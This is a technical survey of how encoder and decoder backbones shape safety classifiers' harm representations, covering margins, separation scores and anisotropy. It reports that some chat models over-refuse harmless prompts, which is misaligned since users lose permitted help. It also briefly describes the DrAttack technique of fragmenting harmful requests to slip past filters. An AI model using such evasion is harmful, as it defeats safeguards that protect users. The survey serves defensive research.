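# How Backbone Architecture Shapes the Harm Concepts That Safety Classifiers Learn

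## Encoders, decoders and instruction-tuned models as safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that reads a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and labels it harmful or harmless. Developers almost always build one from a backbone, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They either fit a small classifier on top of the backbone or train the whole model further on labelled examples. The backbone turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and the classifier draws a boundary through the space of those numbers. If the backbone places harmful and harmless text far apart, the boundary is easy to draw and small changes of wording rarely change the label. The usual backbones are encoders, base decoders and instruction-tuned decoders. They differ in which words can influence how the model represents each word, what they are trained to do, and where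 the label is read from.

The request "How can I kill a Python process?" illustrates the differences. It is harmless, since programmers ask it when a program hangs, but it has the same verb and grammar as a request for help with murder. A harmless example that resembles a harmful one is called a hard negative. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite built from such cases, and one of its contrasts is between "kill a person" and "kill a Python process". If we simplify by counting each word and the question mark as one token, the unit of text that a language model processes, the request has eight tokens.

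### What each token can attend to

Encoders and decoders are both transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer the attention step mixes information from other tokens j into the vector of token i, with weights

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that the layer computes from tokens i and j, and m runs over the positions that token i may attend to. In an encoder, m runs over the whole text, while in a decoder it stops at i, a restriction called causal masking. A decoder's matrix of attention weights is therefore lower-triangular, with zeros everywhere to the right of the diagonal.

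In an encoder, the vector for "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" draws on "Python process" from the first layer on. In a decoder, "kill" attends only to "How can I kill", so at every layer its vector is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention a Python process or a person. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) shows that when sentences begin the same way but end differently, the decoder Mistral-7B produces identical vectors for their shared opening. If the text is entered twice, the second copy of the opening can attend to the ending in the first copy, so its vectors differ between the sentences. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that two copies produce three non-zero blocks in the attention matrix, one of which has no causal restriction.

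Advocates of encoder classifiers cite this difference. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) argues that an encoder picks up harm signals that arrive late in a text. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders suit safety classification because it is a task of reading, not writing. But a decoder can also combine "kill" with "Python process" at its last token, which attends to both. Causal masking only prevents it from combining them earlier, at "kill" itself, and whether that hurts classification depends on which tokens the classifier uses.

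### What pretraining rewards

Encoders usually learn by filling gaps. Training hides some of the tokens and minimises

−Σ log p(t_i | the visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions i.

When "kill" is hidden in the example, the model has to predict it from the words on both sides. The words "a Python process" make "kill", "stop" and "start" plausible and "murder" much less so. Training on such predictions pushes the vector at each position towards the sense that fits the whole sentence.

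A decoder learns to predict the next token and minimises

−Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)), summed over every position i.

At "a", a decoder has to spread its probability over "process", "person", "wasp" and many other words, and at the question mark it has to predict the text that follows. Its last vector is therefore used for prediction, and information about harm is useful there only to the extent that harmful requests tend to be followed by different text than harmless ones.

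For years, comparisons of encoders and decoders used models that also differed in size, data and training recipe. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) removed most of that problem with Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same data. Within a pair, only the attention pattern and the training objective differ. (The encoders were trained with 30% of tokens hidden, and 15% in the last phase.) Because the attention pattern and objective change together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

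An instruction-tuned model starts as a base model, which is a decoder with only ordinary pretraining. Its developers then continue next-token training on instructions followed by the replies they want, and usually also train it to refuse harmful requests. The attention pattern stays causal, but the likely text after a question changes. A base model might continue with another question, as if listing posts from a forum, while an instruction-tuned model answers or declines. Whether a request is harmful therefore directly affects what the instruction-tuned model has to predict at the end of the prompt.

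Instruction-tuned models can also refuse safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. They attributed this to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

### Pooling and read-out

A backbone produces one vector per token, but most classifiers need one vector per text, so the token vectors are reduced to one in a step called pooling. BERT, the best-known early encoder, has a special marker in first position for this purpose, and the marker can attend to everything after it. In a decoder, the first position attends only to itself, so its vector is useless for classification and the last token is the natural choice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes such a classifier, which scores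 a prompt at the marker that closes the user's turn.

Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. On a decoder, this dilutes the difference between harmless and harmful prompts that start with the same words. "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" share their first five tokens, so five of the eight vectors averaged for the first prompt are identical to five of the seven averaged for the second. Mean pooling can still work on decoders. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it at every layer of Llama and Qwen models.

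The step from activations to a verdict is the read-out, and there are three common ones. A probe leaves the backbone frozen. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

P(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the pooled vector, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Jiao and colleagues start from linear probes, one per layer, keep the activations with the largest weights and feed them to a small neural network, so their final boundary need not be linear.

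A trained classification head can have the same formula, but training also changes the backbone, so the activations change along with the decision boundary. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) adds three linear heads to the encoder ModernBERT and updates all of the encoder's weights.

Most guard models, which are models trained specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, use a generated word instead. Their input contains a safety policy and a conversation, and their output begins with a verdict. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, read the classifier's score from the probability of that first token. If z_safe and z_unsafe are the scores that the model assigns to the two words as its next token, then

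P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

A lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives a probability of 0.88. Google's ShieldGemma team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, asks for "Yes" or "No" and adds two adjustable constants:

P(violation) = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of the word. A temperature T above 1, or a positive α, moves the result towards one half. With T = 2, for example, the same log-likelihood lead of 2 gives only 0.73. The team's published scores use the plain two-word formula, with T = 1 and α = 0.

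Classifying by a generated word works much like a linear probe. In most decoders, a word's score is the dot product of the last token's final vector h with a fixed vector u for that word. The score of "unsafe" minus the score of "safe" is therefore (u_unsafe − u_safe)·h, and the probability of "unsafe" computed over just these two words is σ of that difference. The decision boundary is linear in h, with a direction set by the model's vectors for the two words, and fine-tuning adjusts h to fit that direction.

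*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary chat model as a classifier, without any guard training. It compares the model's average log-probability for refusing openings ("I'm sorry, but …") with that for agreeing ones, and classifies a prompt as harmful if the refusing openings score higher by a large enough margin. This measures how ready the model is to refuse, so a chat model that wrongly refuses the Python question will also misclassify it as harmful.

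### Harm concepts and the three labels

From here on, a harm concept is a measurable structure in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless text. The simplest candidate is a direction w along which harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. A model can have a harm concept in this sense without understanding harm. For example, a direction that tracks the word "kill" would separate harmful from harmless text quite well in many datasets. The Python request is a useful test because such a direction would misclassify it.

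Under this definition, a harm concept also depends on a set of labels, and three kinds are in use. Prompt harm labels record whether the request should go unanswered, response harm labels record whether the reply contains harmful content, and refusal labels record whether the reply declines the request, whether or not the request should be answered. Inan and colleagues separated the prompt and response tasks. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added refusal and used a Python request to show that response harm labels cannot replace refusal labels, because the reply is harmless whether it gives the command or refuses.

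| Request | Reply | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | Gives the command | no | no | no |
| Kill a Python process | Declines | no | no | yes |
| Kill a person | Declines | yes | no | yes |
| Kill a person | Gives a method | yes | yes | no |

People find harm harder to label than refusal. Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each item, and agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. Labeling harm and refusal separately in a dataset does not establish that a model represents them separately.

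Five datasets supply most of the evidence on these labels:

- XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all with alarming vocabulary, and 200 unsafe contrasts.
- OR-Bench, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, has a hard set of prompts that provoke needless refusals and a toxic set of truly harmful ones.
- BeaverTails is a large collection of prompt–response pairs with harm labels.
- WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompt–response pairs, direct and adversarial, with human labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal.
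- HarmBench collects harmful requests for testing how well models withstand attack, and guard developers use both the requests and models' replies to them.

Rao and colleagues extended XSTest with model replies. In a table of response-harm scores, "XSTest" usually refers to this extension rather than the original prompts.

### From toxicity classifiers to guard models, and back to encoders

Before chatbots, the task was to find abuse in online posts, and the standard tool was an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa with a classification head. HateBERT (2021) was a BERT retrained on abusive content from Reddit. When Inan and colleagues introduced Llama Guard in December 2023, they objected that existing moderation tools used small transformers, enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish the user's part of a conversation from the chatbot's. They instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter decoder,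 Llama 2, on fewer than 14,000 examples and wrote the policy into its input.

Other classifiers kept this design but changed the base model, training data or output. WildGuard (June 2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 87,000 examples, many of them adversarial. ShieldGemma (July 2024) started from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and gave a probability for each type of harm. Qwen3Guard (2025) started from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, was trained on 1.19 million examples and added a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy.

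Encoders never went entirely out of use as safety classifiers. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, is a BERT-type classifier with at most 86 million parameters. Interest in encoders revived with ModernBERT, a 2024 model with up-to-date pretraining and a long context window. *JavelinGuard* (2025) tested five classifier designs on ModernBERT and two other recent encoders, NeoBERT and EuroBERT, against prompt injection and jailbreaks. More work followed in May and June 2026: Zaratiana and colleagues' 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, Na's 395-million-parameter encoder, the comparison by Jeon and colleagues, and the family of 145 to 209 million parameters that Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) presented in *GLiNER Guard*. Developers choose encoders mostly to save compute, since an encoder classifies a text in a single pass. They report accuracy near that of much larger decoders, with exceptions.

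### What else differs when the backbone differs

Almost every comparison in this literature changes several things along with the backbone.

**Size.** Zaratiana and colleagues set their encoder against decoders 23 to 90 times larger. Size can't explain an encoder that keeps up in such a contest, but it may well explain one that falls behind. The effect within a single family gives some idea of scale: from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard's average F1 on English prompts rises from 88.1 to 90.0. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, here on a scale of 0 to 100.)

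Na does not attribute his model's score to its encoder design, because ModernBERT's pretraining is newer than that of its rivals. Rao and colleagues trained six decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same examples, and their results suggest how much pretraining matters among decoders. F1 on WildGuardTest ranged from 88.2 to 89.5 for prompt harm and from 75.0 to 78.7 for response harm. Two of the six, Llama 2 and its descendant Tulu 2, differ mainly in instruction tuning. Tulu 2, the instruction-tuned model, scored 0.4 points lower on prompts and 3.6 points higher on responses. An encoder–decoder gap smaller than the spread among these six decoders is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

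Na fine-tuned the encoder by updating all of its weights, but fine-tuned the larger decoders with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The learning rates also differed.

Encoder guards generally classify with a head and decoder guards by generating a word, so the usual comparison changes both the backbone and the read-out. Qwen3Guard offers both read-outs on the same family of decoders. On English prompts, the generated word beats the head by 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters and by 0.2 at 4 billion. The Qwen Team reports that the head scores around two points lower on average, but that figure includes responses, which the head has to judge token by token from incomplete text. Comparisons with probes can also differ in training. Jiao and colleagues matched backbones carefully, but trained their own classifier on the benchmarks' training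 splits and used the rival guards as released.

**Input length.** Na's encoder reads at most 512 tokens, while Llama Guard was trained on sequences of up to 4,096. The shorter input leaves out harm that begins late in a long reply. Minko and colleagues partly attribute their encoders' weaker results on responses to fixed context windows. A short limit is partly a design choice, since the ModernBERT classifiers in *JavelinGuard* accept 8,192 tokens.

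Jeon and colleagues trained encoders on the majority vote of seven automated judges, whose agreement across 563,000 examples was low (a kappa of 0.23). Dropping the contested examples raised kappa to about 0.8 but removed 45% of the data, including most of the borderline cases. Their final test is also flawed because it scores models' replies against the prompts' labels, so a polite refusal of a harmful request counts as harmful.

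Benchmarks also differ in how strictly they define harm, and Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", makes the effect measurable. When "controversial" counts as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 90.8 on prompts from Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, and 68.3 on prompts from OpenAI's more permissive moderation set. When it counts as safe, the same model scores 76.3 and 80.7 on the same prompts. Changing only how borderline cases are counted therefore shifts F1 by 12 to 15 points, several times more than the differences between backbones that these comparisons are meant to detect.

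## What a dense and stable margin is, and how to measure one

A classifier can label every test example correctly and still be fragile, because some examples may lie so close to its boundary that a slight change would carry them across. The margin measures how much room an example has. Let x be the vector that the backbone produces for a text (the h of the probe formula), and let y be +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. If the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, the geometric margin is

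y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of w. This is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary, with a minus sign if x is on the wrong side. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score w·x + b is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5. A harmful text at that point has a margin of 4, and a harmless text there has a margin of −4. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary and the margins where they were, but it multiplies the score by ten and pushes the stated probability towards 0 or 1. A classifier can therefore become more confident without gaining any margin.

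*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) describes distance to the boundary as the size of the change needed to alter a prediction. That change is to the activations, but people change them only indirectly, by changing words. If a new wording moves x by some vector δ, a correct verdict flips only when the component of δ toward the boundary exceeds the margin. A margin of 4 is ample if paraphrases typically move x by 1, but nearly useless if they move it by 20.

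### Why raw distances mislead

If one backbone's activations were exactly ten times another's, every margin would be ten times wider, but the verdicts would be the same. Real backbones do differ in scale. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares activation norms at the first layer and finds them high in the Pythia and StarCoder families and lowest in OpenLLaMA. Three generations of OLMo fall in a similar range, probably because they inherited a training recipe. Norms also grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which therefore expresses changes to activations as a fraction of the norm rather than in raw units.

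The problem is much smaller within one layer of one model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measures last-token norms on 5,918 question–answer pairs in eight models. From the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of the norms is at most 14.6% of their mean. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also finds tightly concentrated norms in seven decoders from four families, including a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that norms are less regular in Gemma models than in Llama and Qwen models, but it also suggests that norms carry little of the information a classifier needs. Linear probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the raw activations, and probes given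 only the norm did little better than chance.

The usual remedy is to divide the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes:

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / s

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors, or centroids, of the harmful and harmless texts, and s is the standard deviation of each class along the line joining the centroids. Rescaling the activations multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, so D does not change.

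If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same spread, equally common, and the boundary lies midway between them, then D determines the error rate. Each mean is D/2 spreads from the boundary, so the share of texts on the wrong side is Φ(−D/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, is Φ(D/√2). Two imaginary backbones show how far raw distance can mislead:

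| | Distance between means | Spread | D | Error | AUC | Texts within half a spread of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 31% | 0.76 | 34% |
| Backbone B | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 0.998 | 6% |

Backbone A puts its classes five times as far apart and makes about fourteen times as many errors.

The spread has to be measured along the direction that the classifier uses. If backbone B has 4,096 dimensions and a spread of 0.5 in each, a typical text lies 0.5 × √4,096 = 32 from its own class mean, sixteen times the distance between the two means. The error is still 2%, because nearly all of that scatter runs parallel to the boundary. When the spread differs between directions, the best linear classifier tilts away from the noisy ones, and D becomes the Mahalanobis distance, the square root of (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the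 classes. Estimating Σ in thousands of dimensions takes a lot of data. It is simpler to fit a probe on some texts, project other texts onto its direction and compute D there. The texts have to be different because a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can usually separate its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random.

### Working definitions of density and stability

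Neither "dense" nor "stable" has a settled technical meaning for safety classifiers, so this section uses working definitions. A margin is dense if both classes are compact, training examples cover them well, and few texts fall near the boundary. It is stable if verdicts stay the same when the text is reworded, the dataset or the training seed changes, or a successor replaces the backbone. Each part of these definitions has to be measured separately.

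| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Compact classes | D on texts that the classifier did not train on |
| Coverage | Distance from a new text to its nearest training example of the same class, divided by the typical distance between training examples |
| Few texts near the boundary | Share of new texts within half a spread of it |
| Survives rewording | Share of verdicts that change between paraphrases |
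| Survives a new seed | Share of texts on which two training runs disagree |
| Survives a new dataset | Fall in AUC from the training dataset's own test split to another dataset |
| Survives a successor model | Share of verdicts that change when the same recipe is refitted on the new backbone |

The half-spread cut-off is arbitrary, and any fixed fraction would work as long as every backbone gets the same one. Some of these tests are more informative for one read-out than another. A regularised linear probe on a frozen backbone has a single best solution, so changing the seed barely moves it, and drawing a new training sample is more useful. A classifier that updates the whole backbone can reach a different solution on every run, so changing the seed is a useful test there. The dataset test needs care, since AUC can fall merely because the second dataset's labels follow a different policy.

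Stability alone is worth nothing. A classifier that calls everything harmful never changes a verdict.

### Hard cases for the definitions

A direction that only tracks words like "kill" can pass the density tests and the seed test. If only the harmful requests in a dataset contain such words, the direction gives two compact classes, a large D and hardly any errors on held-out texts. The Python request then falls deep inside the harmful class, with a large negative margin. The remedy is to compute D between the harmful texts and the hard negatives alone. Averaging over all harmless texts would hide the hard negatives, because most harmless texts look nothing like a harmful request.

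Compact classes can also be in the wrong place. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) studies defences against multi-turn attacks that draw harmful replies out of a chat model. After training with four existing defences, the activations for some harmless requests, such as a question about the harmful effects of meth on the body, lay among those for harmful requests. The paper's own method moves the activations for harmful content to those for refusals. It also adds a loss that penalises any positive cosine between the refusal activations and the activations for such harmless requests. A cosine depends only on angle, so the scale of the activations does not affect this loss.

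The closest rival to X-Boundary is circuit breaking, which moves the activations for harmful content away from where they were but has no term for separating the harmless look-alikes. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods cut the success rate of one attack from 58.5% to 16.5%, but the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused rose from 6.8% to 23.6% with circuit breaking and to only 8.4% with X-Boundary. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern. Attack success was 15% with circuit breaking and 16% with X-Boundary, while refusal was 45.2% and 19.2%. Attack success alone doesn't reveal this difference, which lies in where the harmless look-alikes end up.

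In the remaining case, the representation is fine but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Moving backbone B's boundary from the midpoint to the mean of the harmful class makes the classifier miss half of all harmful texts and raise almost no false alarms. D is still 4 and the AUC is still 0.998, because both describe how the classes are arranged, regardless of where the boundary is. The mistake does show up in the geometric margins, which are now negative for half the harmful texts.

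*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Its filter turns each prompt into a vector of length 1 with a 33-million-parameter embedding model, then passes it to a small classifier that blocks the prompt if its harm probability is at least 0.25. At that cut-off, the filter caught every prompt in two families of disguised attacks. A third family, DrAttack, breaks a harmful request into pieces and reassembles them inside a harmless-looking template, and catching it required a cut-off of 0.03. For a logistic classifier, that means lowering the raw score needed to block a prompt from −1.1 to −3.5. If few harmless prompts have harm probabilities between 0.03 and 0.25, the classifier ranks the prompts correctly and only the cut-off needs to change. If many do, the classifier is ranking DrAttack prompts among harmless ones, and a lower cut-off catches more attacks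 only by blocking more harmless prompts.

### Separation scores as safety diagnostics

Some researchers have begun to use distances between classes to explain why one chat model is safer than another. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory as a way to connect a model's behaviour on safety benchmarks with its internal geometry. The toolkit's "separation score" is the distance between the centroids of safe and harmful representations, not divided by their spread. The paper lists higher scores as better.

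Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct scores 1.89. Zhang and colleagues infer that its safe and harmful texts overlap so heavily that neither a linear nor a nonlinear boundary can separate them, and they link this to weak defence. Gemma-3-27B-IT, an instruction-tuned decoder of similar size, scores 2,998.57. They consider such extreme separation a problem too, because it leaves the model too little resolution for borderline cases, and they cite its results of 71.93% on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of detecting medical falsehoods.

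Neither inference follows from the scores. If Mistral's spread were 0.5, a distance of 1.89 would mean an error of about 3% in the Gaussian model. If Gemma's were 3,000, its distance would mean an error of 31%. These spreads are invented, but without the real ones we can't tell from the scores which model is better separated. The choice of layer may add to the problem, because the toolkit can pick each model's best layer by the separation score, which favours layers with large activations.

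*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives independent reason to suspect Gemma's scale. It reports that the first token of a text has an outsized norm in Gemma-3 models, with a ratio that peaks at 11 in the 12-billion-parameter version. It also compares a geometric measure of depth with a reference value. For Gemma-3-27B, the gap is −8.3% on raw activations and +7.4% once each token's vector is normalised, so even the sign depends on scale. The anomaly is absent from a randomly initialised Gemma, which suggests that training, and not the architecture alone, produces it. If the toolkit reads only the last token, the first token can't explain the separation score, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about any raw distance in this family.

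The evidence for Mistral's weak defence also seems to be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 26.74% on Flames, but the figure is almost certainly a harmless rate. *FLAMES* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 2,251 adversarial prompts in Chinese. Its main measure is the harmless rate, the percentage of replies that receive the top mark of 3. ChatGPT's harmless rate (46.91%) and the attack success rate against it (53.09%) add up to 100%. An attack success rate of 26.74% would therefore make Mistral safer than all 17 models in the original evaluation, the best of which, Claude, had a harmless rate of 63.77%, while a harmless rate of 26.74% would put it close to the bottom. The other benchmark figures that Zhang and colleagues quote alongside it are safety rates, where higher is better. If this one is too, Mistral's result is indeed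 poor.

It is still weak evidence of whether the model can tell harmful text from harmless text. Flames contains only attacks, with no harmless requests for comparison. A reply usually has to avoid harm and point out what is wrong with the request to earn a 3. One prompt comes from someone who drank a colleague's milk tea and is still thirsty. ChatGPT suggested water and coconut water, and annotators faulted it for not mentioning the colleague. A low rate can result from weak Chinese or a habit of answering politely without comment as easily as from a muddled harm concept.

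### From correlation to cause

Even if the scores were scale-free and the labels right, a correlation across models would be weak evidence that separation makes a model safe. The models also differ in size, developer, training data and amount of safety training, any of which could affect both separation and safety. For example, Zhang and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with InternLM3-8B on another separation measure. Qwen does better on both that measure and HarmBench, but it also has nine times as many parameters. And if low and high separation can both explain a bad result, hardly any result could count against the theory. A fair test would fix the best range of D before looking at new models.

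Comparisons within one model avoid most of this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes pairs of contrasting examples, subtracts one activation vector from the other, and divides the length of each difference by the length of the average difference. If both differences are (3, 0), both ratios are 1. If they are (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has length 5 but their average, (3, 0), has length 3, so both ratios are 1.67. Within a single model, this ratio visibly separates the datasets whose concept can reliably steer the model's output from those whose concept can't. This is still a correlation across datasets, but the backbone is held fixed. Applied to pairs like "kill a person" and "kill a Python process", the ratio would show whether harm shifts the activations in a consistent direction.

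Lu and colleagues come closer to showing causation, because they deliberately changed a given model's representation and saw fewer needless refusals than with circuit breaking. But their training also holds the activations for harmless look-alikes near their original positions, so the separation term may not explain the whole reduction.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define margin differently, as the distance from a class's centroid to the decision boundary. They reduced the activations of Qwen3-32B to their main directions of variation, fitted a linear boundary, and recorded how far several kinds of safety training moved each centroid. These included an earlier method, SafeChain, and their own SafR and SafB, which correct the model's reasoning at the steps that justify answering a harmful request.

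| Training | Change in safety margin | Mean of five safety benchmarks (lower is safer) | Change in reasoning margin | Mean of four reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.81 | – | 85.77 |
| SafR | +4.985 | 6.13 | −0.676 | 84.91 |
| SafB | +3.961 | 9.88 | −1.771 | 83.57 |
| SafeChain | +0.378 | 38.81 | −5.260 | 77.19 |

Within this one model, the three methods rank in the same order by margin as by benchmark score, for both safety and reasoning. This is more persuasive than a comparison of Mistral with Gemma, but three methods are very few, and each changed the training data as well as the geometry.

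Centroid-to-boundary distance accounts for where the boundary is, unlike the distance between centroids. For a linear boundary, it is the average geometric margin of the class, so it still ignores spread. For example, backbone A's centroid lies 5 from its boundary and backbone B's lies 1 from its own, yet A is much worse. The boundary that Mao and colleagues fitted also separates safety-related prompts from reasoning problems, not harmful requests from harmless ones. If training moved harmless questions about killing computer processes away from the boundary along with the harmful requests, the safety margin would still grow.

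## Anisotropy: how encoder and decoder representations crowd into few directions

If a language model's vectors were spread evenly through its activation space, the vectors for two unrelated words, such as "banana" and "parliament", would usually be almost at right angles. In many transformers the angle is much smaller because the vectors crowd into a few directions, which is called anisotropy. Researchers at first treated it as a defect, and decoders have a reputation for being more anisotropic than encoders. The term covers several kinds of crowding, and most of them don't change a classifier's margins. If crowding did push harmful and harmless texts together, that would be a reason to build safety classifiers on encoders.

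### Two measures and why they disagree

The older measure is the average cosine. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Averaging it over all pairs of n vectors gives

2/(n(n−1)) · Σ cos(x_i, x_j), summed over all pairs i < j

The result is 0 if the vectors point in all directions equally and 1 if they all point the same way.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, mainly use a different measure, the share of variance in the first singular direction. They subtract the mean vector from every vector, stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, each of which reflects how far the vectors spread along one direction. The measure is

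σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

It runs from 1/d for an even spread over d dimensions to 1 for vectors that all lie on one line.

The two measures can give opposite results, because subtracting the mean removes anything that all the vectors share. Suppose 100 texts have mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, so that every cosine is 0. If the same vector c, of length 10 and orthogonal to all of them, is added to each, any two of the new vectors have a dot product of 100 and each has a squared length of 101. Every cosine is then 100/101, or about 0.99, which indicates extreme anisotropy. Subtracting the mean removes c, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over 99 directions, with about 1% in each.

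The average cosine can also be close to 0 when one direction holds most of the variance. If we add c to the vectors of half of the texts and subtract it from the other half, about half of the pairs have a cosine of 0.99 and the rest −0.99, so the average is close to 0. The first singular direction now holds 99% of the variance. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, found something similar in ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to spot replaced words. Its vectors form tight, separate clusters, which keeps the average cosine low.

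Some researchers compute the variance share without centring. That version counts the common vector, so it gives 99% in both examples.

### What researchers have measured

Ethayarajh (2019) drew attention to anisotropy in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by measuring the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, a decoder, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT, an encoder, was also anisotropic, more so in its second-to-last layer than in its last. The versions compared have the same number of layers and width, but they differ in training data and objective as well as in attention.

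Later measurements made the divide between encoders and decoders look less simple. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, sampled 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia articles. In each model's most anisotropic layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 for the decoder GPT-2, 0.75 for the encoder RoBERTa and 0.51 for the encoder BERT. RoBERTa was therefore closer to GPT-2 than to BERT.

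Timkey and van Schijndel also split each cosine into the contributions of the model's 768 coordinates. In BERT's eleventh layer, a single coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine. Cosines computed without that coordinate explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. One to five such "rogue" coordinates dominated the later layers of every transformer they tested. Setting these coordinates to zero affected the models' predictions far less than their contribution to the cosines would suggest. Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, corrected the problem and made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

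GPT-2's representations, however, remain crowded even after their common offset is removed. Bihani and Rayz measured variance along the principal components, which are the singular directions of centred data. The top ten accounted for 17 to 24% of the variance in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2. Most of GPT-2's share came from the first component, especially in layers 3 to 8.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found the same kind of profile in many more decoders. They ran Wikipedia text through three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and through the decoders GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon-7B, and the chat or instruction-tuned versions of the two 7B models. In the decoders, the variance share rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. In the encoders, it is more even across layers. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because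 the smallest OPT model also has the peak and is about as large as the smaller BERT, but differences in training data and objective could. The Ettin pairs of encoders and decoders would allow a cleaner test because they share training data, but no study in this section includes them.

A 2026 comparison found nearly the opposite pattern. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, studied one encoder, EuroBERT, and two decoders, Pythia and SmolLM2, at several points in training. They took the activations of each layer's feed-forward part (the step that follows attention), reduced them to a set of concept directions and counted how many principal components it takes to cover 70% of the variance. A low count means strong crowding. These are the counts at the end of training:

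| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT, 210 million (encoder) | 93 | 1 | 34 |
| Pythia, 410 million (decoder) | 96 | over 100 | 1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million (decoder) | 53 | over 100 | 1 |

Here the encoder's representations crowd most in the middle layers, and the decoders' in the final ones. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the vectors that pass from layer to layer, while Bernas and colleagues measured what one component adds to them. But a claim such as "decoders are most anisotropic in their middle layers" depends on which activations one samples.

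### Proposed causes

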